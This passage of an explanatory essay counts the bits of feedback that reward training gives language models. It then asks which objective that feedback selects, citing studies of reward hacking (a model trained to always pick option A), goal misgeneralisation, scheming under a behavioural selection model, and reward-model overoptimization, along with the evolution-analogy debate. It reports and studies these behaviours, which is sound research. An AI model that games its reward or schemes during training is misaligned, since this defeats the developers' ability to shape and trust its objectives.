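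Their most useful result for counting bits is a training method that skips the usual reward stage. It takes a few hundred answers from the base model, marks each as right or wrong, and adjusts the model only at the points where it is uncertain. The method matched or beat full reward training on six mathematics tests. Each mark gives at most one bit, so the total is at most a few hundred bits, although finding suitable problems may have taken more.

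Akgül and colleagues conclude that reward training selects among things the base model can already do. The evidence is good for single tokens but weaker for whole answers, because an answer made up entirely of likely tokens can be very unlikely. If 20 of its tokens each had a probability of 1/4 under the base model, that model would make all 20 choices about once in a trillion attempts. But Akgül and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models, allowed many attempts at each problem, solved more problems than their trained versions, so the base models could already produce the right answers on those tests.

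### When a larger adapter fails

An adapter with excess capacity can harm training, although counting bits suggests it shouldn't. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen 3 8B by reward on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.3 per cent at rank 1 and 73.1 per cent at rank 64, but it collapsed to 4.7 per cent at rank 128. In the failed runs, the updates were concentrated in a few directions. Adapters of the same general kind, but with a built-in structure that spreads the update over many directions, didn't collapse.

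Thinking Machines had seen no such collapse. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the training set-up, including smaller batches and a single pass through the problems. When they used the constant learning rate that had worked for Thinking Machines, all their adapters failed at this batch size.

Two other base models stayed near zero whatever the adapter. Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned well at rank 1 on Thinking Machines' easier problems, reached 2.7 per cent at best with LoRA, and Apertus 8B reached 2.3. A low pass rate gives a model little feedback, but that alone doesn't explain the failure. At a pass rate of 2.7 per cent, an attempt carries up to 0.18 bits, so the run's roughly 43,000 attempts could carry about 7,700 bits, 37 times what the 13 numbers can hold. Kazakov and Javat suggest that pretraining makes the difference, since Qwen 3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens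 and the other two on about 15 trillion. With only three models, they can't rule out that other differences between the models explain the result.

The explanation that all the bits concern the task therefore holds only for a model that is already close to solving it. A few bits are enough when the right method is among eight that the model tries, but a model that has to discover the method needs many more, and it gets almost none while it keeps failing.

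### Ceilings, learning and finer rewards

The figures of 320,000, 205,000 and 5.3 million bits are upper limits on feedback, not measures of what a model learned. The 13 numbers show how much the two can differ. Some of the feedback is also noise, since a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning or fail because it wrote a correct answer in the wrong format. A pass-or-fail bit also records only whether an answer passed the check, which may not test what the developer intended.

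The change in a model's behaviour can also be much larger than the feedback that caused it. Suppose one bit of feedback decides whether a model reasons briefly or at length, and this decision shifts the distribution of each token by 0.1 bits of relative entropy. Over a 1,000-token answer, the relative entropy from the old behaviour is 100 bits, and the same shift occurs on every prompt. Relative entropy measured on the outputs, as in the penalty that developers use in reward training, therefore can't be used to count the bits of feedback a model received.

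Rewards with more possible values can carry more information. If a program runs 20 tests on software and reports how many passed, the result can carry up to log2(21), or about 4.4 bits. If it reports each test separately, the limit is 20 bits, but the result carries at most 1 bit if the tests always pass or fail together. Ord notes that a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few.

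Rewarding each step of a long task helps in the same way, provided that training applies each score to the step that earned it. A task with 100 steps can then provide up to 100 bits instead of 1. The scores reach 100 bits only if the model gets half the steps wrong. If it gets 99 out of 100 right, they carry about 8 bits.

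## What a count of bits says about which objective was learned

Feedback can carry many bits and still leave open which objective a model has learned. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a language model on multiple-choice questions whose right answer is always option A. Choosing A without reading the question earns the same full reward as answering correctly, and the trained model chooses by position. Similarly, an agent that learned a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level still ran to the end when the coin was somewhere else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where different goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not outside it. If an agent keeps its abilities outside training but pursues the wrong goal,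 the result is goal misgeneralisation.

### Objectives that earn the same reward

We can treat the candidate objectives as types, with reward setting their fitness. Suppose that before reward training, a model has probability 0.2 of following the intended objective, answering correctly, and probability 0.3 of following a proxy, choosing option A. The remaining 0.5 covers objectives that lead to wrong answers. Each question removes the objectives that give a wrong answer to it.

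| Stage | Intended | Proxy | Others | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – |
| The others fail | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 more questions with answer A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| One question with answer B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.32 |

Removing the other objectives takes log2(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Every question with answer A then multiplies the probabilities of the intended objective and the proxy by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2 to 3 however many of these questions are used. Urns 3 and 4 behaved the same way, because each colour was as likely to come from one as from the other. One question with answer B removes the proxy and adds log2(1/0.4) = 1.32 bits.

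A flawed answer key has the opposite effect. If the right answer is B but the key lists A, the question removes the intended objective, and the information gain is only log2(1/0.6) = 0.74 bits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the same reasoning to coding agents. If some of the tests that score an agent's code are wrong, an agent that aims to pass every test scores higher than one that aims to write correct code.

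The argument assumes that the two objectives earn the same reward in every episode, but they often don't, because one is easier to carry out. If the model finds the right answer only 90 per cent of the time, the intended objective loses a tenth of its weight relative to the proxy on each question. After 20 questions with answer A, the intended objective's share drops from 40 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

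The argument also assumes that training multiplies weights as selection does. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that plain gradient ascent doesn't. In their model, each candidate policy i has a number η_i, and its weight w_i is proportional to e^(η_i). Gradient ascent on the average reward R changes η_i at the rate w_i(r_i − R), where r_i is the policy's own reward. If two policies have the same reward r, the logarithm of w_i/w_j therefore changes at the rate

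(w_i − w_j)(r − R)

so the policy with more weight pulls further ahead as long as the average reward is below r. Suppose the intended objective and the proxy earn 1 and the others earn 0. By the time the others have fallen to 1 per cent, the proxy has 82 per cent and the intended objective has 17. Selection would have left them at 59 and 40. The proxy's lead keeps growing without limit, though more and more slowly. The distribution that maximises reward minus a relative-entropy penalty does keep the ratio at 2 to 3, because it multiplies each probability by e^(r/β). Under plain gradient ascent the starting weights therefore matter even more than they do under selection.

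### Rewarded alike, behaving differently

Barzdukas and colleagues also built known candidates into a language model by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as one of two characters with roughly equal probability. Alice answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses otherwise identical questions labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. After reward training on 480 questions labelled A, the model nearly always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on those labelled B. Training on B alone produced the same pattern with the labels swapped. Choosing between two equally likely characters takes one bit, but that bit also determined how the model treated questions that were not in the reward training.

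In a larger version, 20 characters each answered three of six labels. Reward training on labels A, D and F selected the only character that answers all three, and accuracy on the other three labels dropped to zero. Selecting one character out of 20 takes about log2(20) = 4.3 bits.

In a third version, three characters answer questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. They made up 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Reward training on questions from 2025 favours the second and third equally. If their ratio had stayed at 3 to 1, the second could have reached at most 75 per cent, but it reached 81. That fits the amplification that Barzdukas and colleagues proved, although the model's shares after fine-tuning may not have matched the data exactly. Further training on questions from 2026 raised the third character to 96 per cent. Accuracy on questions from 2027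 stayed at zero throughout, because none of the characters answered them.

The experiments show that a model's success in training need not determine its behaviour elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put these characters into the model, so the results don't establish that ordinary pretraining produces such clearly distinct candidates.

### Where the prior comes from

When several motivations earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on the prior. The behavioral selection model describes three kinds of motivation that can earn the maximum reward. An AI may seek reward itself, or something close to it. It may have a long-term goal and behave well in training to further it, which researchers call scheming. Or it may have a patchwork of narrower habits that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Arguments about the prior point in different directions. A single general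 motivation may take fewer weights to represent than a patchwork. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which favours scheming, but reasoning from a distant goal takes extra time, which favours habits. The intended motivation may start with a high prior because human text and the developers' own specifications make it salient. The essay gives no numbers for these considerations, so they can't yet replace the 0.2 and 0.3 of the example.

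Experimenters can partly estimate which objective an agent learned by testing it on choices it never faced in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learn to pursue one goal object, or two in succession, and then enter environments that contain two objects. How often they pick each one measures a preference that in-distribution behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

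A small prior isn't always decisive. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which a pattern of reasoning, such as thinking explicitly about how to earn reward, starts out rare but helps in many training environments. Suppose the pattern has a prior of one in 1,000 and earns 10 per cent more fitness than the alternative in each round. It reaches even odds after about 72 rounds. If what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others, 72 environments with one round each are enough. If nothing carries over, the pattern starts again from one in 1,000 in every environment. In the toy model too, the number of environments needed for the pattern to win rises as its prior falls. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details seriously, since the toy model classifies every attempt as either reward-seeking or not and simply adds up the effects of transfer.

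*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model also leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations. Such reflection could cause two AIs that behaved identically in training to diverge.

### When few bits are enough

The same arithmetic can also be reassuring. Picking out a target with prior probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, so 20 bits are enough when the prior is one in a million. Pretraining may give the intended objective a much larger prior than that, because the text is full of people explaining what they want and why. If so, a few hundred well-chosen judgements could be enough to pick it out, just as 208 bits were enough for most of the improvement in mathematics when the model already had the skill.

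For this to work, the target must already be among the candidates, and the feedback must distinguish it from its closest rivals. With a prior of 0.2, identifying the intended objective takes 2.32 bits, but 1.32 of them have to come from a question whose answer isn't A. No amount of information about other matters can replace that question. Few bits are needed, but the developer has to know which rivals to rule out.

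Marklund and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about objectives that score outcomes instead of actions. An agent that behaves randomly does little harm. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network just falls over. But an extremely capable robot that maximises a random reward function would do all it could to reach some arbitrary state of the world, which would probably be a disaster for people. Under their conditions, doing better than this requires the designer to supply an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

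The two views are compatible if pretraining counts as part of the designer's message. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the message includes everything through which the true reward influences the substitute. Human text depends on human preferences, so it counts, and it contains far more bits than any set of ratings. How many of those bits concern preferences is unknown. A model may also have learned from text what people want without making it the objective it acts on. In the example, a model that always chooses A may know that the answer is B. Reward training then has to select the right use of that knowledge with only a few bits, and the intended objective and the proxy are tied again.

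### Reward that rises and then falls

Developers often can't measure the reward they care about, so they train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Overoptimization happens when the predicted reward keeps rising but the true reward falls. For example, suppose a model gives a plain reply 70 per cent of the time, a good one 29 per cent and a misleading one 1 per cent. The true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model gives the misleading reply a 2. Each round of selection multiplies a reply's probability by 4 for every point of predicted reward.

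| Rounds of selection | Relative entropy from the start (bits) | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.24 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 4.10 | 1.67 | −0.37 |
| Without limit | 6.64 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Selection first makes the good reply common, because it was plentiful to begin with. The misleading reply grows faster but starts out so rare that it takes two rounds to do serious damage.

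Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for the people and supplied the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used its judgements on pairs of replies to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, and optimised language models against those. Let d be the square root of the relative entropy from the starting model, in natural units. The gold reward followed

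d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at four times the relative entropy of the peak. With reinforcement learning it returns at about 7.4 times the relative entropy of the peak. They chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, or from about 6 natural units of relative entropy to about 10, and the prediction held. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

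The curves can't be used to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more relative entropy than best-of-n for the same gain. Relative entropy also counts changes to a model that have nothing to do with reward, so Gao and colleagues conclude that it is a poor measure of how much optimization different methods have done. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold reward.

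### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the reward model would not by itself explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Selection on the prediction then raises both by the same amount, and half of the relative entropy goes into selecting for error. The true reward still rises, but more slowly than with a perfect reward model. Gao and colleagues point out that a fall requires something else, such as errors that grow in unusual replies. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the reward model's accuracy matters most where rewards are highest. If it is inaccurate there, results can look acceptable at small relative entropy but collapse as relative entropy grows.

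Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that penalizing relative entropy gives no protection if the errors in predicted reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Suppose a worthless reply has a predicted reward of 1,000 and a probability of one in a million. Raising its probability to one in 100 adds 10 points to the average predicted reward, with a relative entropy of 0.12 bits. If the predicted reward is a million and the probability one in a trillion, raising the probability to one in 100,000 adds the same 10 points with a relative entropy of 0.0002 bits. The probabilities of the model's other replies hardly change, so the average true reward stays about the same. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty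 on relative entropy can raise the average true reward to any level.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The highest-reward token sequence they could find was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would take about 19 bits and raise the average reward by roughly 0.02. They admit that the independence assumption is weaker, and the falls Gao and colleagues measured suggest it fails in practice.

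A penalty on relative entropy also can't correct a reward error on an output that is already common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty reward functions over the same short list of outputs. One overrates rare, poor outputs, and as optimization increases, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40, much as in the table. The other overrates the model's most common output, and even a policy that can make only small changes to what it conditions on ends with a true reward of 0.04 and a predicted reward of 0.87.

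### How far a given amount of feedback can take a model

How much relative entropy is worth spending depends on how much feedback the reward model received. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, but they found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They suppose that the rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of replies, and a fraction f of all replies suit any given prompt. The model's average gain in true reward is then at most

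σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2fM))

where K is the relative entropy in natural units. The part with K is the familiar σ√(2D). The other part reflects how many replies the developer knows anything about. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2fM suit the prompt, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean.

If one reply in 100 suits a given prompt, the limits are as follows.

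| Comparisons | Most feedback they can carry (bits) | Relative entropy worth spending (bits) | Ceiling on the gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| 300,000 | 300,000 | 12.6 | 4.2 |

Feedback grows 500-fold down the table, but the ceiling less than doubles. The bits in the second column cover all replies together, while those in the third measure the choice of a single reply. Optimization beyond the amount in the third column can only exploit the reward model's errors.

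Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a reward model with 70 billion weights as the source of true reward. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest true reward each could reach on 128 new prompts. With the smallest model and noiseless comparisons, this peak fitted a straight line in √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a line in √M. More data clearly brings sharply diminishing returns. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. With the larger reward models, the square root fitted better. The tests with more comparisons also used more prompts, from two up to 1,000, so the gains may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

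The theory also treats replies the developer never compared as complete unknowns, although a reward model that generalises gives some information about them. All the replies in the test were new to the reward model, so the good fit suggests that the form of the rule holds despite this simplification, but the ceilings in the table may not be accurate.

### A child, a cookie and a genome

Natural selection is the most-discussed case in which a learned objective differs from the criterion that shaped it. It favoured people who left many descendants, but people use contraception. In a published conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky about what this implies for AI, the writer Scott Alexander asks why a child whose parents punish stealing usually learns "don't steal" and not "don't get caught stealing". If the parents catch every theft, the two rules earn the same punishments. Alexander suggests that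 young children may be bad at judging when they will get away with it. A child who steals when it seems safe is then punished more than one who never steals, and so settles on never stealing. In this account, limited ability favours the intended rule, whereas in the multiple-choice example it favoured the proxy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, answers that children respond to punishment in this way because evolution built them to. The difference from AI, he says, is "about the size of the information bottleneck." The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. If 90 per cent of it is junk and a tenth of the rest describes the brain's wiring, about 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits, have to specify a brain with 100 trillion connections. Evolution also works slowly, through random copying errors, and mostly reuses existing parts. Empathy, for example, may have been a small addition to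 the ability to predict other people by imagining being them. Gradient descent directly changes far more weights, and there is no reason to expect it to find the same simple solutions. Yudkowsky therefore expects that no loss function will produce human morality in an AI the way it arose in people.

Alexander objects that the genome matters only through the brain it builds, so an engineer who copied the brain's structure and gave it the same experiences should get the same result, however evolution found that structure. Yudkowsky replies that human experience isn't in a form that gradient descent can use. This reply applies to current training methods, but it doesn't answer the objection for an engineer who could also copy the brain's learning rules. Alexander later accepts that he confused evolution's learning over generations with a child's learning over a lifetime.

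### What a bottleneck does to the solution

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a small genome can specify. By the paper's rough estimate, listing the wiring of the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits, a hundred thousand to a million times more than the genome can hold. The researchers trained a small network, standing in for the genome, to generate the weights of a larger one. The small network takes labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. For recognising handwritten digits, a small network with about 2,000 parameters generated a network with 600,000 weights that was right 94 per cent of the time without any training of its own, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained one. For a video game, performance held up until the small network was about 3,500 times smaller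 than the large one.

Their results on a simulated running animal, rewarded for forward speed, bear on the choice between objectives. Ordinary networks often earned the reward by tumbling or sliding on the animal's back. Networks generated from a genome about a fifth of their size ran normally and earned comparable reward. The bottleneck changed which of several well-rewarded solutions the networks learned, as a change in the prior would. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the compressed networks also adapted faster than the uncompressed ones, which first had to unlearn these ways of moving.

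This supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, since a limit on size favours some solutions over others with equal reward. But it suggests that an engineer could add such a limit to a neural network without using evolution. The result comes from one simulated animal and a few training runs. Shuvaev and colleagues also note that their method passes learned weights back into the genome, which real organisms cannot do, and that it uses gradient descent at both levels.

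### Is evolution a fair comparison?

Critics of the comparison argue that evolution's feedback differs too much from training's. A genome receives feedback once per generation, in the form of how many offspring survived, and everything the animal learned is lost when it dies. The brain, meanwhile, learns from its own internal rewards throughout life. At two updates a second, it makes over a billion updates in 20 years. Evolution therefore shaped the learning rules and the internal rewards, and the brain learned the rest from experience. On this view a modern human is a new system that learned from different data, rather than an old system in new surroundings. People's indifference to their genetic fitness is then to be expected, because the two levels of learning have very unequal resources. Developers, by contrast, train the network itself on a loss that they choose, and correct it at every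 token.

This reply is strongest for pretraining, where a single token can supply more feedback than a pair of parents receives from selection in a generation. It is weaker for reward training on long tasks, where giving a whole answer one pass or fail is more like scoring a lifetime by the number of offspring. Even there, reward training differs from selection because a developer can also score the reasoning along the way, and because the model starts with everything it learned from text, whereas each animal starts from its genome.

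Others argue that genetic fitness was never a target that humans could have missed. Cold weather favours thick fur and hot weather thin fur, and bacteria do better making a toxin in some conditions and worse in others. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours each trait at the time and doesn't describe a fixed goal, much as J measures how far frequencies moved and not what moved them. On this argument, the gap between human aims and fitness can't show how far a system trained on one consistent reward would stray from that reward.

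One objection is that selection favours equally all rules that do equally well in current conditions. In a cold place, "grow thick fur" and "grow thick fur if it is cold" leave the same number of offspring. Evolution couldn't select for fitness itself, so which rule spread depended on what was easier to build and run. The same would be true of an AI trained on human approval. Another objection is that a stable reward doesn't prevent the problem. A program that learns Go is always rewarded for winning, but it may still acquire tactics that happened to win against its past opponents. For the concern to hold, drives need only be general enough to produce new behaviour in new conditions, as when the ancient drives of curiosity and fear of death led to a new kind of campaign that eradicated smallpox. Defenders of the argument answer that people from any period would recognise the motives behind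 that campaign, and that new behaviour from old drives is a much milder departure than a complete break with the original aims. The objections are convincing that a departure can occur, but neither they nor the example of evolution provides an estimate of its size.

The speed at which selection can add information to a genome bears on why people have no direct drive to maximise their descendants. At one bit per generation, the 60 million bits that Yudkowsky allots to the brain take 60 million generations. A shortage of feedback could then explain the missing drive, and a language model trained on trillions of tokens wouldn't have that shortage. If selection came anywhere near the much higher bound of Hledík and colleagues, evolution had ample information to build such a drive, and its absence needs another explanation. Perhaps simple appetites for food, sex and the company of children left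 as many descendants as deliberate planning would have, while using less energy and leading to fewer mistakes. In that case, more feedback of the same kind wouldn't produce the drive.

A faster rate weakens Yudkowsky's claim about instincts, as it did Worden's about language. Human morality could then depend on a great deal of evolved detail, which an engineer who copied only the main features of the brain would miss. The 7.5-megabyte limit still holds, because the rate determines how quickly selection can fill the genome, not how much the genome can hold.
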